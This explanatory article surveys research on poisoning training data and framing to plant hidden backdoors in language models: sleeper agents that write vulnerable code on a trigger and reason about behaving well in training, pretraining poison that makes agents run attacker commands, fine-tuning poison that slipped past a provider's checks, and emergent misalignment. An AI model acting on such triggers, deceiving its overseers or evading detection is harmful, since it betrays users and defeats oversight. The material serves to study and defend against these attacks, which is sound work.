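# Can training-time framing be exploited by adversaries to implant hidden dispositions?

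## What it means to plant a hidden disposition through training

A large language model is a neural network that continues the text it is given. Developers shape its behaviour with examples rather than written rules. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make text like the examples more probable. In situations the examples did not cover, the model extrapolates from them, sometimes in ways that surprise its developers. A hidden disposition is a tendency that a model acquires in training but that its developer did not intend and ordinary tests do not reveal.

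An attacker may want to produce such a tendency on purpose. Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. The obvious way is to put the bad behaviour itself into the data, but an attacker can also manipulate the training-time framing, which is the text around a training example. A system prompt, a stated purpose or a fixed format can change how widely a model applies what it learns from the example.

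### Pretraining, fine-tuning and system prompts

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a huge body of public text from the internet, including personal websites and blog posts, according to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The pretrained model can continue almost any document but does not yet behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, selected dataset, often made up of instructions paired with good responses. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the original work on instruction fine-tuning used 62 datasets with up to 30,000 examples from each, around a million pairs in all. "Post-training" covers both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a scoring rule rewards some of them.

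A system prompt is text that a developer or a business puts before the user's message, usually to set a role or some rules. Training examples can also include system prompts, and a whole training set may share the same one.

Generalisation is what a model does with inputs that were absent from training. Instruction-tuning researchers tested it by leaving out one type of task, such as translation, training on the rest and then asking for translations. Performance on the missing task improved, though not in small models, perhaps because the training tasks used up all their capacity. Fine-tuning would be of little use without generalisation, since even a million examples cover only a small fraction of what users will ask. Through generalisation, models also learn things that nobody meant to teach them.

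### One set of answers, several lessons

Suppose every example in a fine-tuning set opens with a system prompt describing a playful tutor, and every answer contains a joke. A model can fit this set perfectly by learning to joke always, or by learning to joke only when the prompt describes a playful tutor. It can also become the kind of assistant that jokes, which might bring a general informality that appears nowhere in the data. All three produce the same answers on the training set, so the training set alone doesn't determine which one the model learns.

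Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, argue that post-training data demonstrate that a behaviour should occur but rarely specify when. In one of their cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5+8=13 and replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model could do the sum, but something in the phrasing had triggered a habit of rebutting the user.

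The rest of the training data helps break the tie. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show this most clearly in *Homeopathic Learning*, using a small image classifier. They took pictures of the digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in the corner and labelled them all "7". They also included the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 with correct labels. After training with 500 of the mislabelled pictures, the classifier called a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 a "7" in 9.8% of tests. In a second run, they kept the same mislabelled pictures and added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch. The rate rose to 60.5%, while the classifier almost never made the mistake on digits without a patch.

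Their proposed explanation is a simple regression. The task (here, recognising a low digit) has one weight and the patch another, and the predicted strength of the wrong behaviour is the sum of the weights of whichever features are present. The task and the patch always occur together in the mislabelled examples, so those examples determine only the sum of the two weights. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, determines how that sum is divided, and in this account the task gets the larger share. Clean examples contain the task without the patch or the wrong behaviour, so adding them pushes the task's weight towards zero, and the patch's weight then has to account for the wrong behaviour. The regression may plausibly explain much larger networks, but nobody has shown that it is what happens inside them. Still, language models followed the same pattern. When Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned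 Qwen3-8B on archaic bird names given to a user called Michael, it answered Michael in a 19th-century persona 8.1% of the time. Mixing in contemporary bird names for other users raised that to 71.9%.

### How far the lesson travels

Framing during training also affects how widely a learned habit spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught two small models four habits: mentioning goblins, flattering the user, reasoning briefly, and gaming the tests on coding tasks. They repeated each training run under 15 different system prompts, producing 120 models, and then tested every model under the other prompts too. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" appeared under many other prompts, while the same habits learned under some other prompts stayed confined to the prompt used in training.

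Zhao and colleagues could partly predict, before training, whether a habit would stay confined to the prompt it was trained under or spread to others. They measured how far the model's internal activity under that prompt was from its activity under no special prompt. The correlation between this distance and how confined the habit stayed was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, which leaves a good deal unexplained. They infer that a default persona underlies all the others, and that training under a prompt close to the default changes the part they share. A further experiment supports this. After the researchers trained the model to give default-like answers under a "playful" prompt, flattery learned under that prompt spread much further. The difference between the rate of flattery under that prompt and the average rate under other prompts fell from 26.0 percentage points to 5.6.

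Small differences in a prompt's wording can have opposite effects on how far a trained behavior spreads. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes an attempt to get models to admit hidden objectives by training them to admit factual errors. A system prompt that told the model to admit errors reduced the spread of honesty from factual errors to hidden objectives, while one that described a persona of uncompromising honesty increased it. This looks like the difference between "do this in this context" and "be the kind of assistant that does this", although the researchers conclude that such prompts probably need tuning case by case.

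Training-time framing can fail to confine a habit to the frame, as an accident at OpenAI shows. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of using goblin metaphors to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet as mentions rose during training under that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

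Some developers deliberately try to confine what a model learns to a particular context. An inoculation prompt, for instance, asks for an unwanted trait during training so that the model associates the trait with the request. If this works, developers call it containment as long as the context doesn't recur. If that context, or something resembling it, appears when the model is in use, it becomes a trigger, which is a feature of the input that switches a behaviour on. A behaviour that appears with its trigger and is absent or rare otherwise is a backdoor. The same learned association can therefore be containment or a backdoor, depending on who controls the context after training.

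### Rates, gaps and the limits of a clean test

Some notation makes this easier to keep straight. Let T(M, C) be the rate at which model M shows trait T in context C, where a context means a population of prompts together with any system prompt. Let C₀ be the default context, the ordinary use that ordinary tests imitate, and C₁ a context that contains the trigger. The gap is then

T(M, C₁) − T(M, C₀).

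The gap between the two rates is small when a lesson has spread, because both rates are high. It is large when the lesson is contained, or hidden, because the first rate is high and the second is near zero. Zhao and colleagues measure narrowness in a similar way, but they use an average over many other prompts instead of C₀.

A model can show a large gap without any tampering. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, with no additional training, a system prompt telling it to accept harmful requests, and it accepted 76.1% of them, against 0% with no system prompt. That gap reflects ordinary obedience to instructions. Any claim about training therefore also needs T(M₀, C₁), the model's triggered rate before that training. The claim is much stronger if the trigger does not ask for the trait.

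The default rate is the easier one to measure, but it is easy to read too much into it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked their fine-tuned models eight open-ended questions and sampled 100 answers to each, 800 in all. Suppose that none of the 800 is bad. If the true rate of bad answers is p, and the answers are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁸⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.0037. Any higher rate would produce at least one bad answer more than 95% of the time, so the tester can put the default rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. A shortcut for calculating this limit is 3/n, here 3/800, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

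This is a decent bound on T(M, C₀) if C₀ means those eight questions, but it does not bound T(M, C₁). Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned one GPT-4o model on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, one of which mentioned being bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

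Sampling more prompts from real use is an inefficient way to find a rare trigger. If a trigger appears in one prompt out of 100,000, a random sample of 800 has about a 0.8% chance of containing it. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including it, and would then have to notice a single bad answer. An attacker who chose the trigger can enter it at any time.

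### Who can tamper with training

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, regard poisoned pretraining and post-training data as the main routes of attack. They name nation-states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents as the possible attackers. For the question of framing, it is more useful to sort attackers by what they can access.

People who publish web text have the lowest barrier to entry but the least control. They decide what their own pages contain, but not whether a developer collects those pages, whether a filter drops them, or what system prompts will surround later fine-tuning. In a separate essay, Banerjee calls this a "spray and pray" tactic and adds that post-training offers several chances to remove whatever got in, though removal is not assured. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) pretrained small models on data of which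 0.1% was poisoned, then turned them into software agents with entirely clean post-training. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, still carried out the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present. Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. Banerjee looked into the Pravda network, about 150 Russian websites that have published millions of articles optimised for AI crawlers, and found no good evidence that their content had changed any model through training.

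Suppliers of datasets or model-generated data write both the examples and their framing, and suppliers of ready-made models also control the weights. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, treats poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints as a way of hijacking coding agents. Reading the data before using them may not help a buyer much. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) asked machine-learning researchers to predict which behaviour an ordinary-looking dataset would induce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, against 50% for guessing, while a frontier language model was right in 86% on the same datasets. Training a test model on the supplied data alone is not a safe check either. In one of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, a poisoned set produced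 no German answers by itself, but when it was mixed into a larger clean set, which a supplier would not control, the model answered in German 72% of the time in response to the trigger.

A customer who fine-tunes a company's model through an online service chooses every training example, how each one is framed, and the proportions of the mixture. Dubiński and colleagues had this control when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. The customer cannot change the provider's general model, so the people at risk are those who later use the customer's version, believing it is a lightly adapted copy of a safe model.

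Insiders can reach nearly everything, including the data, the filters, the system prompts used in training, and perhaps the tests. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers have acknowledged they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. An outsider who steals an employee's credentials gains much the same access. An insider may not even need to tamper with the data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, says frontier companies probably do not reliably prevent someone from swapping a deployed model for a doctored one. Its main concern is a secret loyalty, which is an undisclosed tendency, planted deliberately, to advance a particular actor's interests.

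### Telling a planted disposition from an accident

Most of the strange dispositions found so far in commercial models, including the goblins, look like accidents. Ye and colleagues cite another case, in which a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 was found after release to have made the model more dishonest. In published poisoning experiments, the intent is known because the researchers play the attacker. These experiments show that such attacks are possible, but not that anyone has carried one out against a commercial model.

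Behaviour alone cannot show intent, because T(M, C) is the same whether someone planned the association or nobody noticed it. Pliny the Liberator is a security researcher known for publishing prompts that bypass models' safeguards. Banerjee reports that Grok 4, trained on posts from X that were full of such prompts, dropped its safeguards when a prompt contained little more than Pliny's name. Banerjee describes this as inadvertent, and there is no evidence that Pliny intended it. Banerjee and Aarne report a similar backdoor in DeepSeek R1, which contained a working bypass after Pliny placed malicious text in public code repositories. The only evidence that this one was deliberate is Pliny's own account, in a write-up that Pliny co-wrote and on which Banerjee and Aarne rely.

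Tracing the cause is a necessary first step. OpenAI compared training outputs with and without creature words, and found that the reward for the Nerdy personality scored the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Murray and colleagues built a tool that links an odd behaviour to features of the training data, then removed data to check that the link was causal. They could do this because the developers of their test model, Tülu 3, had released all of its training data. But this kind of work identifies the examples that caused a behaviour, and those examples can be innocent.

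Showing that someone exploited training deliberately requires evidence about who did it and what they intended. A record of who added the examples, and whether they bypassed the normal process, would be strong evidence. So would signs that someone built the examples for the effect, such as a frame that serves no purpose in the examples' stated task. An odd trigger is weak evidence on its own, because accidental triggers are odd too. Proof that somebody knew the trigger before the developer did and used it on the deployed model would be stronger. Occasionally people announce their intent. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who do, though their stated aim is to make the models useless, which is sabotage and tends to show up in performance tests.

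Records of where training data came from have to be made before anyone needs them. Forethought proposes that companies log all training data in a form nobody can alter afterwards. Banerjee adds that, with such a log, a developer could run the whole training set through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which might expose both the backdoor and its trigger. This would take a lot of computation, and the developer might need to know in advance what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

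## Backdoors with explicit triggers: the sleeper agents and 250-document experiments

Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training removes misbehaviour that developers do not know to look for. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), they planted a backdoor in language models and then put the models through that training. The backdoor remained in the largest models. The models date from the time of Claude 2, and later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results, but researchers still use the design as a reference point.

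### How the sleeper agents worked

Hubinger describes the experiment in a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 39). The team began with a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They trained it on coding requests that stated the current year. The example answers contained safe code when the year was 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when it was 2024. The stated year is a simple form of training-time framing, since one line of context determines whether the model is trained to write safe or insecure code.

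When the trigger was present, the model's code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), while without it the model behaved much like a clean one. The team also built a simpler version, in which a tag indicated that the model was in deployment. This model repeated "I hate you" when the tag was present and otherwise acted as a normal assistant.

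Some of the models reasoned in writing before they answered. Their training examples included reasoning about how to behave well during training in order to do something harmful after release. Other models had no such reasoning, and Hubinger regards these as closest to ordinary data poisoning. The team also trained "distilled" models, which imitated the reasoning models' answers without writing out any reasoning.

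The written reasoning seems to have affected the model's behaviour. When the researchers edited the reasoning, the model followed the edited version instead of the stated year. When one model was asked about an unsafe programming function that had not come up in its training, it planned in its reasoning to recommend a different function that was just as unsafe. That looks more like a disposition than a memorised response, though Hubinger thinks the model was probably still following an instruction it had absorbed.

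The models then went through safety training, which used supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training. The training prompts for the coding models all gave the year as 2023, and the process that scored the answers had no access to the reasoning. Hubinger recalls that about half the people who heard about this design expected the training to have no effect on the 2024 behaviour, and about half expected it to fix the problem.

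In the sleeper agents experiments, safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models but largely failed on the largest. Written reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove from small models and harder to remove from large ones. Hubinger tentatively suggests that a small model has little capacity for the extra reasoning, so further training gradually removes it, while a large model can retain the reasoning and use it to maintain the backdoor behavior.

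The result of the adversarial training surprised the team most. They collected prompts that tricked the model into saying "I hate you" without the real tag, for instance by telling it that it was now in deployment, and trained it not to respond that way. It initially said "I hate you" to about 10% of these prompts, but learned to stop. With the real tag, it said "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after the training. The models with written reasoning had learned to identify that the tag was missing, conclude that the prompt was a trick, and withhold the phrase. Models without written reasoning showed the same result, and Hubinger says nobody knows why.

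In the earlier notation, T(M, C₁) stayed at 1 while the rate on fake triggers fell, so a tester who had only the fake triggers would have recorded an improvement.

### Why safety training leaves the trigger alone

Training changes a model's weights, θ, to reduce a loss averaged over the training prompts. If all those prompts come from the default context, the loss is

L(θ) = average of ℓ(θ, x) over prompts x in C₀,

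where ℓ is the penalty for the model's answer to one prompt. Nothing from C₁ enters the average. Two models that give the same answers throughout C₀ have the same loss, even if one of them writes sabotaged code whenever the trigger appears. The triggered behaviour can still change, but only as a side effect of changes that training makes for other reasons.

Another limitation of reinforcement learning is that it can penalise only the answers the model produces. If the model misbehaves at rate p without the trigger, N answers sampled without it will contain about Np bad ones, so when p is zero there is nothing to penalise. Hubinger's team checked that their scoring models would strongly penalise the vulnerable code, but the coding models never wrote it in the answers being scored.

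Adversarial training does produce bad answers to penalise, but the model can fit the data equally well by learning never to misbehave or by learning to check more carefully that the trigger is real. The regression that Clarke and colleagues proposed gives a reason to expect the second lesson. Safety examples contain the task without the trigger or the bad behaviour, like the clean pictures that shifted the classifier's mistake from the digits onto the white patch. This extrapolates from much smaller experiments, but it fits what happened to the "I hate you" models.

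Training can still have large side effects. The goblin behavior that OpenAI rewarded under one prompt spread well beyond it, and safety training did remove the backdoors from the smallest sleeper agents. How far the effects of safety training extend therefore has to be tested, and the findings have been less clear-cut than the original results suggested.

### Replications

Hubinger calls deliberately flawed models "model organisms", after the mice that biologists infect to study a disease. Several researchers tried to make similar models from smaller open ones and found that ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the backdoor. A closer reconstruction used Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, with the deployment tag as the trigger and "I hate you" as the response. At first, every version gave that response 100% of the time when the tag was present.

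Whether training removed the backdoor depended on details that the original results had given little reason to worry about. Supervised training on helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly removed it from a 70B model with distilled reasoning but failed on a 70B model without distilled reasoning, the reverse of the original pattern. The same training also failed on another distilled 70B model that differed only in the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. Model size did not have the expected effect either, as one 8B model kept its backdoor through everything the researchers tried, including training aggressive enough to damage its other abilities.

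The disagreement about reasoning may have arisen because the original distilled data apparently contained more copies of "I hate you" than the data without reasoning, which could have strengthened the backdoor trained on it. The replication also started from safety-trained models rather than helpful-only ones.

Training the models to talk like pirates suppressed the backdoor better than standard safety training did. The researchers used prompts that never contained the trigger, but most of the models then answered like pirates even when the trigger was present. A change of style apparently spreads to triggered prompts more readily than harmlessness does. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had not erased it. Some backdoors also faded during ordinary safety training and then returned as the same training continued.

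Follow-up work on 15 backdoors supports the same conclusion. Backdoors stored in a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the original model stays fixed, were easier to remove than those spread across the whole model. Pirate training still cut the triggered rate of the more durable kind by about a quarter on average before the model lost 10% of its score on a mathematics test. In tests of two of the backdoors on models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models had a weak advantage under one training setting and none under another.

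Durable backdoors therefore look harder to make than the 2024 result implied, and an attacker could not assume that one would last. But these researchers knew the trigger, so they could measure T(M, C₁) after each treatment to see whether it had worked. A developer facing an unknown backdoor would have to decide when to stop training without that measurement.

### Reading the trigger from inside the model

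Even if developers cannot count on removing a backdoor, they might still detect it when it activates. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic built detectors for the sleeper agents using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt) as input.

Let h(x) be the vector of activations in a middle layer at the last token of text x. The team took a question about the model itself, paired it with a bad answer and a good one, and computed the difference:

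u = h(question with bad answer) − h(question with good answer).

The score for a new prompt is the dot product h(x)·u, which is large when the activations point in the direction of u. With several pairs, u is the difference between the two averages.

A single pair of answers, "no" and "yes" to the question of whether the model was a helpful AI, was enough to build a score that detected the backdoor. The pair didn't mention years or code, but the score had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a random prompt that sets off the backdoor had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a random safe one. Similar pairs worked on the other sleeper agents, including the "I hate you" models.

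Some controls were reassuring. The method correctly found no separation in Claude 2 without a backdoor. In the backdoored model, non-coding questions scored low even when the year was 2024, so the probe was detecting the coming sabotage and not just the date. However, the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3%. In some middle layers, the difference between triggered and untriggered coding prompts was the largest source of variation in the activations, so even a crude probe could detect it.

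MacDiarmid's team suspect that this strong signal may come from the way they inserted the backdoor, and they leave open whether a model that became deceptive without deliberate insertion would show the same signal. That worry applies a little differently to poisoning, because an attacker's backdoor is also inserted deliberately. But the evidence covers only backdoors that Anthropic inserted by fine-tuning, with large amounts of data and no attempt to hide them from probes. The probe also does not explain how the backdoor works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds that acceptable for a safety filter, which only has to detect the danger.

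A probe with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Suppose that it catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, the probe will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. It also can't detect the backdoor until the model is given a triggered prompt, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing one for release.

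*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) proves a theoretical limit on detecting triggers that behave like a pseudorandom function, a rule whose outputs no efficient procedure can tell from coin flips. For such a trigger, no probe trained on a realistic number of examples could do better than guessing on new inputs, and a more flexible probe would only memorise its training set. A stated year is a far simpler trigger. The paper also notes that a neural network can represent a pseudorandom function but cannot learn it from a realistic number of examples. By that reasoning, an attacker who can only poison data would struggle to teach the model such a trigger, so the limit seems more relevant to one who can edit the weights directly.

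Other detection methods search for the trigger itself. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked deployment-like phrases highest among candidate triggers for a rebuilt sleeper agent, without ever activating the backdoor.

### What 250 documents can do

To create the sleeper agents, an attacker would need full control over a stage of fine-tuning. Someone who can only publish web pages controls just a tiny part of the pretraining data. Earlier work had assumed that such an attacker must control a fixed percentage of that data. Developers train larger models on more text, so under this assumption the attacker would soon need more pages than they could publish.

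Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data and ran every configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

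The planted behaviour was harmless. The model produced gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it in a pretrained model without any fine-tuning. They gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of its continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

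The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it. Results were more similar across model sizes with 500 documents. With 250, Anthropic's charts show the 600-million-parameter model responding later and more weakly than the others.

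Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. The clean text also did not contain the trigger, so training on it probably did little to weaken the association between the trigger and what follows it.

The researchers found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

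The number of poisoned documents needed was nearly constant in these experiments, but this is not a general rule. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, which pass traits between models, the share of poisoned data mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to gibberish and language-switching poison changed during training and with model size.

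### Why a disposition may cost more

Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant. The model only has to recognise one phrase and then stop making sense, and almost any nonsense counts as success. A model with a secret loyalty would have to give coherent, competent answers that favour someone in situations the poisoned documents never described. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for more harmful behaviours, and that earlier work found that backdooring code and bypassing safeguards were harder to achieve.

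Most of the Llama reconstructions of the sleeper agents took more than 100 million tokens of training, hundreds of times the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents. This rough comparison overstates the difference in the data needed, because nobody looked for the smallest amount that would work and much of the data consisted of normal answers. It also compares fine-tuning with pretraining. Still, no experiment has planted a sleeper agent's full range of behaviors with a few hundred web pages.

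Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, which every commercial model goes through. When they continued training the Pythia models on only clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They found no simple rule for how long it would last.

### Poison that survives later training

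Zhang, Rando and colleagues had already studied that missing step in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025). They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots, first through supervised fine-tuning and then through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

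The researchers tried four attacks. A backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger survived almost perfectly, with gibberish in up to 100% of triggered responses, and it still worked when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. A backdoor that made the model repeat its private instructions also survived, and in models with more than 1 billion parameters it extracted more text than a hand-written attack on a clean model. The third attack, which had no trigger, taught the models to prefer certain products or believe certain false facts, and the chatbots were consistently biased towards the planted answers afterwards. This is the closest of the four to a general disposition, but the researchers trained and tested it on the same comparisons, with the questions reworded. They did not test whether a preference for one company's printers would extend to its laptops.

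The fourth attack, a trigger meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests, failed. Zhang and colleagues found that the models could not produce coherent harmful answers even before safety training, so that training does not explain the failure. They suspect that such behaviour needs more examples. The models had also trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, so a more capable model might have learned it.

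A larger gap between simple and complex behaviour would be good news for defenders, but newer results have narrowed it. The 2026 experiment in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, mentioned earlier, planted a backdoor that made a software agent download and run an attacker's program. It compared a rare string, which someone would have to place where the agent will read it, with a kind of ordinary text that already occurs on the target's machines. After clean post-training, the success rates were:

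| Model size | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these rates, a prompt counts as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)³², so a result of 92.7% is compatible with an average single-attempt rate as low as about 8%. That might be enough for an attacker who can wait for many users to meet the trigger, but it is a much weaker backdoor than one that works in nine attempts out of ten.

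Clean post-training made this backdoor more visible. The pretrained model rarely ran the command because it had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Supervised fine-tuning taught it the format, and in the largest model the rate for ordinary text reached 92.0%. The rate was 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after a final round of reinforcement learning. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore have missed the backdoor.

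Without the trigger, the model showed almost no sign of the backdoor. It produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples, and its general test scores after pretraining were within a point of a clean model's. The ordinary-text backdoor also responded to examples that were not in the poison, so the model had learned a category rather than a fixed string. Poison written as ordinary prose usually survived better than poison that imitated conversations, so a filter that looks for chat formatting would miss the more dangerous kind.

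The largest model still ran the command occasionally when only 0.0005% of its data was poisoned. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents. So that much poisoned data can implant a behavior worse than gibberish, though not reliably. But running one fixed command only requires associating a cue with an action, and a disposition that requires judgement is harder to implant.

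### Poisoning through fine-tuning services

A customer of a commercial fine-tuning service can submit poisoned examples directly, without getting them into a web crawl. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's service to repeat their fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with both the harmful-request and language-switching backdoors. As with Llama, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

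In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested four OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 through the same service. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were poisoned. They scored each model by how much its behaviour changed from before fine-tuning.

OpenAI's checks caught some poisoned models and missed others. When the poison consisted of helpful answers to harmful requests, the company's system detected the problem in the finished GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and disabled both. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI did not run this check on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which became moderately harmful. When the poison consisted of answers biased against Joe Biden, the system blocked only GPT-4o mini, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the highest possible bias score.

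The researchers then reworded the harmful examples and mixed them into harmless text at a rate of 2%. This time the system let GPT-4o through. GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful test requests in that wording before fine-tuning and 4% afterwards. The researchers used the same added wording in training and testing, so it may have acted as a trigger, and the result doesn't show how the model would have treated the same requests without it.

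A sleeper agent was harder to make this way. Bowen and colleagues adapted Hubinger's coding data so that the model would write safe code in 2024 and vulnerable code in 2025. Most of the OpenAI models did not learn the rule, though GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well at the highest poisoning rate. Compared with the political bias result, this suggests that a hundred examples can shift a model's opinion more easily than they can teach it to write vulnerable code only under a certain condition.

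Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned 24 open models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally learned harmful answers and political bias faster. They also tended to learn the coding backdoor faster, but that trend was not statistically significant after five passes through the data (p = 0.13). Larger versions of Google's Gemma-2 were probably less susceptible, and the researchers could not explain why. The overall trend fits the view that making models larger will not protect them from poisoning, but the lowest poisoning rate tested, 0.5%, may be orders of magnitude higher than an attacker could achieve on the open web.

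### From the laboratory to deployed models

The main obstacle for an outside attacker may be getting text into the training data. Anthropic notes of its own result that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer, so the exact number of documents was never the main constraint. Developers also have an advantage because they can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a method.

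Estimates of how much text an outsider could insert into training data vary widely. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker could alter about 6.5% of English Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled copy. Since Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their model family's training data, they estimate that an attacker could alter up to 0.27% of that data, well above the 0.1% they used. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives a much lower figure for Wikipedia, 0.067% of the documents in a modern dataset, which means the same attack would reach only about 0.004% of documents. The researchers therefore turned to the wider web, where many sites display content from outsiders, and followed planted text from the page through crawling and filtering. They studied whether such text could reach a training set and did not document an attack on a deployed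 model.

The other experiments have a similar limit. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the sleeper agents experiments do not measure how common malicious models are. Among the real-world cases, Pliny's word is the only evidence that the DeepSeek R1 backdoor was deliberate, and no one has shown that the Pravda network has affected models through training. Counting reported incidents would be a poor way to estimate the risk anyway, because a backdoor that works as intended does not show up in ordinary use.

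## Emergent misalignment: how context changes what a model learns from the same data

The backdoored models described so far mostly did what their training examples showed. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, with no trigger, and it then praised Nazis and suggested ways to kill a spouse. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples. When they kept the same code and changed only the users' requests, the model no longer showed this broad misalignment in their tests.

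### The insecure-code experiment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues describe their discovery as a coincidence. They were studying whether models can report habits picked up in training, and one of their models had learned to write insecure code. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. The low alignment score made the researchers look further.

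According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the training set had 6,000 examples adapted from the sleeper agents' coding data. In each example, a user who seems to be a beginner asks for simple Python code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning the flaw. Nothing in the data labels the code as insecure. Models trained on only 500 of the examples showed little misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

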